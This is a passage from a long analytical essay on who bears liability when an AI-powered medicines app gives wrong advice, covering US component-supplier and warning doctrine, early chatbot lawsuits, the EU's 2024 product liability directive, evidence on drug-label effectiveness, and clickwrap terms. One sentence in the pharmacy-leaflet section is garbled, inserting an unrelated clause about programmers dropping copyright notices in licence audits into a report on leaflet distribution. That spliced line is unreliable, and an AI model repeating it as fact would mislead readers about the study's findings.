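Makers of components have a further defence under section 5 of the Third Restatement. They are liable for harm from a finished product only if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if they substantially took part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. The rule exists because a company that sells screws or valves can't supervise every machine that contains them.

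Courts apply the same idea to raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a California court held that a supplier of silicone compounds did not have to warn people about the health risks of breast implants, even though it knew what the implant manufacturer was making. The material was not inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated, the manufacturing process substantially changed the material, and the supplier played only a limited part in making the implants.

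A developer can argue that a general-purpose model is much the same, because the developer doesn't know enough about medicine, teaching and car repair to foresee every danger in every product that customers build. Google's position is particularly strong because its API terms forbid medical advice. Under section 5, a component seller has no duty to warn about dangers that arise because a sophisticated buyer chose a component unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. A use restriction could therefore protect Google in court even though the patient has never seen it. A developer that encourages health businesses to use its model would find this argument harder to make.

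But the comparison with raw materials is weak in two respects. The Restatement says that sand or gravel can't be defectively designed, whereas developers design and train their models. A model that misstates doses in every product that uses it may well be a defective component, and the defence doesn't cover defective components. An app firm may also change the model very little, adding only a page of standing instructions and a logo, so that most of what the patient receives still comes from the developer.

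The app firm can't avoid its duty to warn by blaming the model. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the families of two sailors who had developed cancer sued the manufacturers of turbines, pumps and blowers used by the Navy. The manufacturers had delivered the equipment without asbestos, but it needed asbestos parts to work properly. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part that it knows or has reason to know will make the combined product dangerous, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. The majority thought that the manufacturer of the main product was often better placed to warn about the combination. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, argued that the company that made the dangerous part should warn about it.

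*DeVries* concerned maritime law and doesn't bind state courts, but its reasoning fits a medicines app that can't answer questions without a model. The app firm is in the turbine manufacturer's position and would have to warn about a danger it had reason to know of, even though another company created the danger. This wouldn't remove any duty the developer has, though the developer might use it to argue that the app firm should give the warning. Gorsuch's reasoning would place the duty on the developer.

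### The first AI cases

American courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI. The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. She also sued Google, arguing in part that it had supplied a component of the app.

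The judge allowed this claim to proceed in May 2025. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so her decision did not establish what Google had done. She noted that Google would not count as a component supplier if the app's founders had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had provided computing services without which the product could not have existed. A Google spokesperson denied that the company had created or managed "Character.AI's app or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

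Google's ties to the app were unusual. The founders had come from Google, which later rehired them and licensed their technology in a $2.7 billion deal. A developer that rents its model to thousands of customers is much less involved in each product, so a claimant would find it harder to show that the developer had substantially taken part in building the app. It would be easier to show that the developer had supplied a component, since the app firm sends every question to the developer's model. The dispute would then be about whether the model was defective.

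The judge in *Garcia* also treated the chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app, but not so far as they concerned ideas or expression within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a wider trend in which courts examine how software works and how companies designed it, and refuse to exempt software as a category.

This distinction could hurt the patient's case. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the information in a book was not a product. The app firm could compare a wrong dose to the encyclopedia's description of a mushroom. The patient would reply that the number came from malfunctioning software and that no author had written it. The *Winter* court suggested that software that fails to produce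 the result it was designed for might be a product, which helps the patient.

The parties in *Garcia* told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether Google supplied a defective component.

The largest group of pending cases concerns OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and chatbots that encouraged delusions or failed to discourage suicide. Private claimants filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day. The group behind these suits had already brought a dozen others in California, many of which the courts have combined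 into one proceeding.

The state suits are mainly about false reassurance, which can be as harmful as silence. Special Electric's salesperson also gave false reassurance, telling customers that the most dangerous type of asbestos was safer than other types. But OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public, so the state suits mostly don't test what happens when a developer leaves the warning to a deployer.

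### Would the user have followed the warning?

Under the Second Restatement, published in 1965, a seller that gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it. Courts in many states also use this assumption to help claimants. If a company gave no adequate warning, these courts presume that the user would have heeded one, and the company has to produce evidence to the contrary. Without this "heeding presumption", a patient would have to prove how they would have reacted to a warning that was never given, and a dead patient's family would find this even harder.

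Not all judges presume that an injured person would have followed a warning had one been given, and those who do don't necessarily believe that most people follow warnings. New Jersey's highest court accepted the presumption in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993) for reasons of public policy, such as encouraging manufacturers to warn, while conceding that the empirical evidence might not support it. California's courts have declined to adopt the presumption.

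Researchers have tested many times whether product warnings change behaviour. In the 1980s, some sceptics concluded that product labels had no measurable effect. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997), in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, combined earlier experiments and found that warnings did make people behave more safely. In 2004, Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main published a meta-analysis that examined attention, comprehension, memory, judgement and behaviour separately. They found that people were less likely to comply when compliance took more effort or expense. A patient is therefore more likely to check a label than to phone a pharmacist.

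The largest of the three, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi and colleagues, 2017), drew 243 results from 66 articles. It separated labels about using a product safely from labels meant to persuade people to use less of it or stop. The paper's effect sizes are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 means a perfect relationship.

| Outcome | Labels about safe use | Labels urging people to cut down or stop |
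|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Labels that urged people to stop had less effect on behaviour than on attention, as the step-by-step account of warnings would predict. Labels about safe use instead affected behaviour more than judgement. People may follow a simple instruction such as "wear gloves" without changing their minds about the danger. This is encouraging for a warning such as "Check the label before you take anything", but less so for "AI can make mistakes", which gives the patient no instruction. The labels also worked better when other communications had prepared people for them (a correlation of 0.49).

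These correlations allow a rough check of the heeding presumption. A common convention turns a correlation into two percentages that differ by that amount and lie evenly on either side of 50%. For safe-use labels, this means 69.5% of people behave safely with the label and 30.5% without it. If 100 patients use an app that has no warning, about 30.5 check their dose anyway and the other 69.5 are at risk of injury. A warning would have led 39 of those 69.5, or 56%, to check. Courts in civil cases usually ask what was more likely than not, so the presumption would be narrowly right. For labels urging people to stop, the same calculation gives 18 out of 59, or 31%, so the presumption would usually be wrong.

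The convention is crude because it assumes that half of all people behave safely overall and that a warning makes no one less careful. The underlying studies also measured different things in different settings, and people in an experiment may pay more attention than a tired patient at home. The true figure for an app could easily be much lower than 56%. But the calculation shows why weak evidence about users in general need not defeat the presumption. An injured claimant is typically someone who didn't take the precaution unprompted, so a warning is more likely to change that person's behavior than the average user's.

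The presumption is also partly a decision about who should bear the uncertainty. Because the company chose not to give a warning, nobody can know what the patient would have done with one. Requiring the patient to prove this would reward companies for saying nothing. But under the presumption, some companies will pay for injuries that a warning would not have prevented.

### Why a warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design

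The same assumption can also protect companies. Under the Second Restatement, a product with an adequate warning was not defective if it was safe for people who followed the warning. A strict reading of this rule would let a manufacturer sell a machine without a guard if it had a label warning workers to keep their hands away from the blade.

The law professor Howard Latin attacked this idea in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He argued that even well-written warnings often fail because people overlook, misunderstand or forget them, or can't keep track of all the warnings they encounter. Because manufacturers can foresee these lapses, he argued, a good warning should not excuse a design that they could reasonably have made safer.

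The Third Restatement, published in 1998, takes much the same position. A manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk by changing the design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez*. A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded. Its label warned against mismatching the sizes and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that a safer tyre design was available.

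One reply to Latin is that the meta-analyses show warnings do change behaviour in many experiments, so dismissing them in general would be a mistake. Another is that some risks cannot be removed without spoiling the product. A knife has to be sharp, and some buyers may reasonably prefer a cheaper or more capable product with a warning to a safer one that does less. A manufacturer that could have fixed the problem cheaply cannot rely on either reply. The difficult cases are those where a fix would be expensive or make the product less useful.

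For the medicines app, the patient's lawyer would point to software that checks doses against an official list. If such software is affordable and works, the line "Check the label or ask a pharmacist" may not protect the firm from liability, however clearly it appears. The firm could respond that the list doesn't cover unusual prescriptions and that the software would block many correct answers, but it would need evidence, such as test results. A developer could face a similar claim if it could have trained the model to refuse such questions or to look doses up, though refusing would protect some patients and also frustrate others who need an answer.

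### The EU's new liability rules

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Union, 2024) changes the EU's rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, even if people use it over the internet. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Member states must write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so patients in a late country may have to use the older national rules for now.

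The app firm is a manufacturer under the directive because it offers the product under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. The developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services, which seems wide enough to cover a model that an app uses through an API.

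Warnings count for less under the directive than in the older American approach. A court must consider labelling and instructions when it decides whether a product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. But the directive's preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Under the preamble, manufacturers should also allow for foreseeable lapses in users' concentration. A firm that knows its users skim the screen would therefore find it hard to rely on small print as a defence.

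The directive also has no direct equivalent of the defence in *Webb*. It lists the circumstances in which a company escapes liability for a defective product, and warning a reliable middleman isn't one of them. A developer could still argue that a model with clear instructions was not defective. The developer also has a defence if the problem came from the design of the finished product, for instance if the app cut each reply to two lines and so removed the model's advice to check the dose.

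The directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability towards the injured person, so a developer's statement that its service comes "as is" has no effect on the patient's claim. The developer and the app firm can still agree between themselves who finally pays, subject to national law. Suppose a court finds both companies liable and awards a patient €400,000. The patient can claim the whole amount from either. If the app firm has only €20,000, the developer may have to pay the entire award and then recover what it can from the firm under its indemnity.

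The developer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the app firm dropped a warning, because another company's failure doesn't reduce liability for a defective product. But the injured person's own fault can reduce it. If the app clearly told the patient to check the label and the patient didn't, a court may reduce the compensation, so a warning that failed to prevent an injury could still leave the patient bearing part of its cost.

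The patient may also face the argument that the app's advice is information, since the directive excludes information as such. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled on a similar problem in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The patient has a stronger case than the newspaper's reader, because a medicines app is software that produces its advice by running, and the directive covers damage that software causes in this way. Until a court rules on such a case, however, companies will probably cite *Krone*.

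Two other provisions help patients prove their claims. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the developer's tests on doses and its internal record of dosing errors, even if the app's users never saw them. If the technology still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, provided the patient shows that one is likely.

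The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property and private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a customer who loses savings on an AI agent's advice, or a job applicant rejected by a biased tool, would need other laws. A proposed AI Liability Directive might have made some of those claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by late October members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back.

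## What drug labelling shows about warnings passed through professionals

American courts let drug companies warn doctors instead of patients because the courts expect doctors to use the warnings. Researchers have tested whether doctors do, along with most of the other steps between a drug company and a patient. They found that US pharmacies reliably give patients written information, but patients often misunderstand it, and some warnings to doctors have barely changed prescribing.

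### The documents

In November 2026 the US medicines regulator, the FDA (2026), ordered a new warning for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The drugs may increase the risk of a rare eye condition that can damage sight. A warning like this starts in the professional label, a long technical document, and may then appear in several other documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Does the FDA approve it? | Intended readers |
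|---|---|---|---|
| Professional label | Manufacturer | Yes | Doctors and pharmacists |
| Boxed warning, a bordered paragraph at the top of that label | Manufacturer | Yes | Doctors and pharmacists |
| Letter to health professionals | Usually the manufacturer | It often reviews the text | Doctors and pharmacists |
| Medication Guide | Manufacturer | Yes | Patients taking certain drugs |
| Pharmacy leaflet | Usually an outside publisher | No | Patients |
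| Bottle label and warning stickers | Pharmacy | No | Patients |

Medication Guides and pharmacy leaflets are easy to confuse because both may come in the same bag. The FDA requires a Medication Guide if, for example, a drug has serious risks that might affect a patient's decision to take it, and the pharmacy must give the guide to the patient. When the FDA set up the system in 1998, it expected to add five to ten guides a year. By 2023 there were more than 550, according to the FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023). The FDA estimates that a manufacturer spends about 320 hours preparing and submitting a guide, according to PolicyRisk's *Drug Warning Labels* (2026).

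Pharmacy leaflets get much less scrutiny. According to the FDA, pharmacies usually buy them from outside companies, which base the text on the professional label. These companies rewrite the manufacturer's words, and the pharmacy may shorten the text before a patient reads it.

### What pharmacies hand over

In 1996 Congress set a target that by 2006, 95% of people with new prescriptions should receive useful written information. It left the work to private companies and barred the FDA from imposing a standard format if they met the target. The FDA then paid for studies of what patients were getting.

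*Expert and Consumer Evaluation of Consumer Medication Information-2008* (Kimberlin and Winterstein, 2008) examined the written information that pharmacies give patients with their prescriptions. Trained shoppers posed as patients with newly diagnosed diabetes and high blood pressure and took real prescriptions for two common drugs, metformin and lisinopril, to 365 randomly selected pharmacies in 41 states. They asked only how long the prescriptions would take and kept whatever paper came with the pills.

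About 94% of the pharmacies supplied leaflets, up from 89% in a similar study in 2001, but the programmers in the licence audits dropped nearly all the copyright notices they should have kept. One likely reason is that pharmacies buy the text ready-made and include it routinely, so nobody has to decide each time whether to warn the patient. The threat of regulation may also have helped. An AI developer could make warnings routine in the same way by supplying one that appears in the deployer's product unless the deployer removes it.

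The quality of the leaflets was less impressive. Experts scored them against about 77 items for each drug, such as side effects, directions and legibility. Leaflets that met at least 60% of the items came with 75% of lisinopril prescriptions and 64% of metformin prescriptions. This standard is lenient, since a leaflet could miss 30 items and still pass.

The leaflets' text was almost always accurate, but it often lost the emphasis of the original warnings. Lisinopril had a boxed warning about harm to unborn babies, and metformin had one about lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. About nine in ten leaflets mentioned these risks, but fewer than 3% put the boxed warning in bold type or a box. Of the lisinopril leaflets, 86% warned people with a history of angioedema, a severe swelling, about taking the drug, but only 2% mentioned that the swelling can be fatal.

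Many leaflets were also hard to read. Only 29% used type of at least 10 points, the FDA's recommended minimum, and nearly 30% used type smaller than 8 points. One had a paragraph of 892 words. For each drug, at most 10% of the leaflets were written at or below the reading level expected of a 13- or 14-year-old.

The leaflets ranged from 33 to 2,482 words, although two publishers had produced nearly all of those that named a publisher. Kimberlin and Winterstein could not tell how much of this variation came from the publishers and how much from changes made by pharmacies. Either way, two patients with the same prescription could receive very different warnings. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre at the time, concluded that the voluntary system "has failed".

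The study is old, covers only two drugs and excluded mail-order pharmacies. Its scoring rewarded completeness without penalising length, so a leaflet could score well by including more than most patients would read. But an AI deployer might follow the same broad pattern with a developer's warning, keeping the facts but losing the emphasis, for example by putting "may misstate doses" in small type below a paragraph about website cookies.

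### What patients read and understand

The bottle label is the document that patients are most likely to see. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006), Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues asked 395 patients at clinics in three states to explain the instructions on five bottles. Depending on the label, 67% to 91% answered correctly. Of the patients with low literacy, 71% could correctly state the instruction to take two tablets twice a day, but only 35% could show how many tablets to take in a day. Someone who can repeat an instruction may therefore be unable to follow it, so a survey that asks users whether they understood a warning could miss the problem.

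Medication Guides are longer and harder to read. Wolf, King and colleagues examined 185 of them in *Usability of FDA-Approved Medication Guides* (2012). The average guide had 1,923 words and required the reading skills of a 15- to 17-year-old, and the researchers judged only one suitable for patients. They also tested 449 patients in Chicago on their comprehension of three guides. The patients could look at the guide while answering, but on average they got only 53% of the answers right.

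Estimates of how many people read this material differ widely. In a survey that Wolf and colleagues published in 2006, 23% of patients at a clinic said they had looked at the guides that came with their medicines. In a more recent national poll, 58% of respondents said they typically read the insert, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025), a draft report from a body that supports the FDA's work. The two groups answered different questions, and people may overstate their reading in polls.

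These measured figures can replace the invented values in the earlier formula. If 94% of patients receive the paper, 23% to 58% of those patients read it, and readers understand a given fact 53% of the time, then 11 to 29 patients in 100 would learn that fact from the paper. This range is rough because the figures come from different studies and documents, and because people who choose to read may understand more than people taking a test. It also doesn't show how many patients would act on what they learned.

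Patients tend to overestimate how well they understand information about their medicines. In the Reagan-Udall Foundation's focus groups, 21 patients rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 on average, while ten health professionals rated their patients' at 2.55. The groups were small, and professionals could be too pessimistic, but when the organisers asked patients to find facts about their own medicines, many missed important details. One discovered that she had been eating a food she was supposed to avoid, according to the paper about her medicine. Another patient had found an interaction by asking ChatGPT, and the doctor admitted, "I should have mentioned that."

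### What doctors do with a warning

Doctors are better placed than patients to use a technical warning, but the best-known test of this, involving the popular heartburn drug cisapride, had a discouraging result. Cisapride could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998, the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning to say that these patients should not take it, and the manufacturer sent health professionals a letter.

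In *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) compared records from the year before the change with those from the year after. They counted how many cisapride users had an illness or another prescription that made the drug unsafe for them.

| Where the patients were insured | Unsafe use in the year before | Unsafe use in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| First managed-care organisation | 26% | 24% |
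| Second managed-care organisation | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

Even if the warning caused the whole decline, it helped only about two users in a hundred. Yet it named the danger and the patients at risk, carried the regulator's authority, and went to licensed professionals who could refuse to prescribe the drug.

The records do not show why so little changed. Some doctors may not have read the letter, and others may have forgotten which medicines were on the list. A doctor might not have known what a colleague had prescribed for the same patient. Some may have known the risk but kept patients on cisapride because they had taken it for years without trouble. Pharmacists could also have caught dangerous combinations, but evidently they often did not.

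In early 2000, the FDA gave doctors a more specific instruction, which was to use cisapride only as a last resort and only after performing an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity (Gottlieb, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*, 2000). By then the FDA had reports of 341 heart-rhythm problems, including 80 deaths, among users of the drug. In March the manufacturer announced that it would end general sales in July. After that, only patients who met defined criteria and whom other treatments had not helped could get the drug (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000). The withdrawal came too soon to tell whether the instruction to test patients would have worked.

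Cisapride was not typical of every drug. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2012), by Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or groups of drugs. Some warnings had large and immediate effects, while many had delayed effects or none. Warnings about a particular drug could cut its use sharply. Repeated warnings tended to have larger but delayed effects, and they affected new prescriptions more than existing ones.

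Doctors found it harder to use a drug more carefully than to prescribe it less. When the FDA recommended extra tests or check-ups, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug, but the increase in monitoring was small and brief. Warnings about one group of patients also often reduced prescribing to patients outside that group. Choosing another drug is easier than arranging a blood test every month or remembering which patients are at risk. An AI deployer might respond similarly to a warning about a model's answers on drug doses, either removing the whole feature or leaving it unchanged.

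Health professionals may also be paying less attention to the FDA's messages. Only three of the ten in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's sessions could recall a recent message that wasn't about COVID-19. Ten people are too few to represent the profession, but they had a sensible alternative: when they needed an answer, they looked drugs up in reference services such as drugs.com. These services often use the FDA's alerts, so a warning can still reach doctors through one more intermediary.

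### When a warning may do harm

The longest dispute about the unintended effects of warnings concerns antidepressants. In October 2004, the FDA ordered a boxed warning that these drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials in which about 4% of the young patients taking the drugs had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No patients in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to weigh the risk and closely monitor patients starting the drugs. In 2007, it extended the warning to young adults.

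Antidepressant prescribing fell after the FDA's warnings, including among people the warnings didn't cover. In *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (2014), Christine Lu and colleagues studied the records of millions of people in 11 health plans. They projected the trend from before the warnings and compared it with actual use afterwards. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projected level among adolescents, 24% below among young adults, and 15% below among adults aged 30 to 64.

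Lu and colleagues also found that poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% above the expected level among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults, or about two and four extra poisonings per 100,000 people. Suicide deaths did not change in any age group. The researchers suggested that the warnings and the alarming news coverage had left some depressed young people without treatment.

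Critics disputed both the measure and the explanation. Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller argued in *Study Findings on FDA Antidepressant Warnings and Suicide Attempts in Young People* (2014) that poisoning records were a poor proxy for suicide attempts because they miss attempts by other methods and include some accidents. Other national data also showed no matching rise in self-harm. Lu and colleagues had used the poisoning records because many health plans did not reliably record whether an injury was deliberate.

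Even a perfect count of suicide attempts would leave doubt about the cause. The study compared whole populations over time, so it could not show that the young people who harmed themselves were the ones who had gone without antidepressants. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the earlier trends would have continued. Antidepressant use had been rising quickly and might have levelled off anyway.

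In 2024, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues, including Lu, published a review, *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one of the 11 examined whether doctors were monitoring patients for suicidal thoughts, and it found no sign that monitoring had increased. Several found declines in visits, diagnoses and treatment for depression, and some found increases in poisonings or suicide deaths. Soumerai and his colleagues called on the FDA to reconsider the boxed warning.

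The review strengthens the evidence that care declined, but some of the studies it relies on used the poisoning data and share their weaknesses. Soumerai had also co-authored the 2014 study, so the review was not an independent check. Defenders of the warning, such as Glen Spielmans and colleagues in *Duty to Warn* (2020), give more weight to the randomised trials, which are better than population trends at showing what a drug does to the people taking it. But the trials did not test the effects of the warning. Antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in some young patients, as the trials suggest, and the warning could still have kept others from treatment that would have helped them.

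The fall in prescribing is well established, while the rise in suicide attempts is possible but unproven. The lack of extra monitoring is a serious problem whether or not attempts rose, because monitoring was meant to let patients benefit from the warning without giving up treatment. In the medicines app, a frightening notice could similarly lead patients to stop asking about doses and guess instead. To detect this, the firm would have to track what patients did after leaving the app, which is much harder than counting how many saw the notice.

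### What has worked better

Patients understand drug warnings better when the wording is clearer. For *Improving Prescription Drug Warnings to Promote Patient Comprehension* (2010), Wolf, Davis and colleagues showed each of 500 patients one of three versions of common bottle stickers. Two versions used simpler language, such as "Use only on your skin" instead of "For external use only", and one of these also had new icons. Patients correctly interpreted 80% of the standard stickers, 91% of those with only simpler language and 92% of those with icons as well, so nearly all of the improvement came from the wording.

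In a later trial, Wolf, Davis and colleagues tested redesigned bottle labels on patients' own medicines (*A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, 2016). The new labels listed doses by morning, noon, evening and bedtime instead of using phrases such as "twice daily". After nine months, 86% of patients with the new labels could show how to take their medicines properly, compared with 77% of those with standard labels. But patients overall were no more likely to take their medicines as prescribed. Adherence did improve among patients with limited literacy and those who took medicines several times a day, which suggests that the new labels helped most where confusion had been the obstacle.

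A stronger approach is to withhold the drug until someone has taken the precaution. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. When it went on sale in the US in 1990, pharmacies could dispense it only to patients with a recent blood test, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality* (1998), by Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues, covers the first five years and 99,502 patients. It reports 382 cases of the blood disorder and 12 deaths, compared with about 995 cases and 149 deaths expected from earlier experience. Honigfeld and his colleagues worked for the manufacturer, and the expected figures are uncertain, but the difference in deaths is large.

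This rule worked even if the patient had never read a warning and the doctor did not remember one. But some patients could not get a drug they needed because of missing paperwork or a late test. The FDA still recommends the tests, but it ended the compulsory programme in 2025, concluding that it was no longer necessary and that removing it would improve access.

An AI developer could impose a similar condition by making its model refuse to recommend a dose unless the deployer's software confirmed that a pharmacist would review the reply. This would be harder to ignore than Anthropic's existing review rule, which a deployer can ignore and still receive the answer. But a dishonest deployer could send a false confirmation, and the review would delay answers that some patients need quickly.

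### The FDA's one-page leaflet

The FDA has been trying to standardise written information for patients since 1979. That year it proposed a leaflet for most prescription drugs, then reduced the plan to a few drugs in 1980 and revoked it in 1982. It tried again in 1995, before Congress gave the task to private companies. In 2008, a group that included pharmacists and consumers petitioned for a single page to replace the various documents patients receive.

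In May 2023 the FDA proposed such a page, called Patient Medication Information. Its four headings would cover what the drug is, important safety information, common side effects, and directions for use. The manufacturer would write it, the FDA would approve it, and the pharmacy would have to give it to patients every time it dispensed the drug. Patients would receive it on paper unless they asked for an electronic version. The page would replace Medication Guides and the package inserts that come with contraceptive pills and some other drugs.

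The FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)* reports that the agency tested prototypes against each other and against existing Medication Guides to see what people understood and remembered. The agency estimates the benefits at between $127.5 million and $4.3 billion over ten years. It expects patients to spend less time looking for information, but says only that harm may decrease.

The rule was still not final in early December 2026. In September 2025, HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed it as a long-term action, with a target of July 2026 for the final version. The government moved it to the final rule stage in August 2026, as Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA*. This means the FDA intends to finish it, but agencies often miss their target dates, sometimes by years, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. The FDA also proposes to introduce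 the page over five years, so patients may not have it for every drug until the 2030s.

A standard page should help with the poor formatting and uneven quality that Kimberlin and Winterstein found. It may do less to get professionals to discuss the information with patients. Australia already has standardised leaflets for all prescription medicines, but doctors and pharmacists there make too little use of them in consultations, according to *Enhancing provision of written medicine information in Australia* (Hamrosi, Raynor and Aslani, 2014).

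### How AI products compare

| Safeguard | Prescription drugs in the US | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Are the people who pass on warnings licensed? | Yes, doctors and pharmacists are | Usually not, though some developers require a professional for certain advice |
| Does anyone inspect them? | Yes, state boards inspect pharmacies | Not routinely; developers mostly monitor prompts and replies |
| Does a regulator approve the wording? | Yes, except for pharmacy leaflets and stickers | No; some laws require an AI notice, but not approved risk warnings |
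| Is there a general system for reporting harm? | Yes, and manufacturers must report serious side effects they learn of | No; laws on frontier models focus on catastrophic risks |

Licensing gives doctors and pharmacists relevant knowledge and a career to lose, but the cisapride warning still failed. A licensed doctor also may not know what a colleague has prescribed. Requiring AI deployers to have a licence would therefore not guarantee that they acted on warnings, although a pharmacist is more likely than a programmer to recognise a dangerous dose.

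A regulator could open the medicines app to check whether the firm displayed a warning, but that would not show whether patients understood it. Wolf's results on Medication Guides show that FDA approval has not ensured understanding either. Approving each warning for AI products could also take too long, because a developer may replace its model before the regulator finishes its review. A regulator could instead test a standard format with users and let developers fill in the details for each model.

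The most serious gap may be the lack of a general system for reporting harm from AI products. Regulators could see that the warnings about cisapride were not enough because they received reports of deaths, and Smalley and colleagues could measure unsafe prescribing because insurers recorded who took which medicines. Many doctors and patients never report side effects. But a patient harmed by the medicines app may not realise that its answer was wrong, and a doctor who treats the patient has no obvious place to report the model that produced it.

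AI developers have some information that drug companies lack. A developer whose model runs through an API handles every question and answer, while a drug company doesn't see what is said in consultations. The developer could search a sample of conversations for wrong doses and tell deployers what it found. Privacy promises may limit these searches, and the conversations don't show whether the patient took the dose, but the developer would not have to wait for someone to report an injury.

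Deployers also have an advantage over doctors, because they have to act on a warning only once. Thousands of doctors each had to remember the cisapride warning every time a patient needed the drug, whereas the app firm can add a dose check to its software. But if the firm ignores the warning, every patient is exposed to the same error, and there may be no pharmacist to notice it.

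## What software agreements show about consent by clicking

The easiest way for the medicines app to warn patients is to put a sentence about dosing errors in its terms of service and have everyone press "I agree" at sign-up. This could satisfy a duty to inform users if the duty doesn't specify where the information must appear. Software companies have obtained agreement this way for decades. Researchers have measured how many people open such terms and how long they keep them open, and found that almost nobody opens them. People do obey some on-screen warnings, and whether they do depends mostly on when the warning appears and what it lets them do.

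### How many people read the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

An earlier version of the paper, by Bakos and colleagues (2009), covers 120,545 visits to software retailers. Visitors opened a licence in 55 of them, and half of those visitors stayed on the licence page for 29 seconds or less. The average licence had 2,277 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read, so someone who stayed for 29 seconds could have read about 6% of it. Anyone who stayed for even one second counted as a reader. The study included only sites where opening the licence was optional, and some shoppers may have learned about the terms elsewhere.

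In a well-known experiment, more people opened the documents, but few noticed what was in them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Its terms, which Sovern quotes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, made users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. According to Slippery Rock Gazette's *It's Worse than We Suspected*, 74% skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent 73 seconds on a text that should have taken 30 minutes. The researchers counted 98% of the students as missing the clause about the child. That figure may be too high, because a student who saw the clause could have taken it for a joke.

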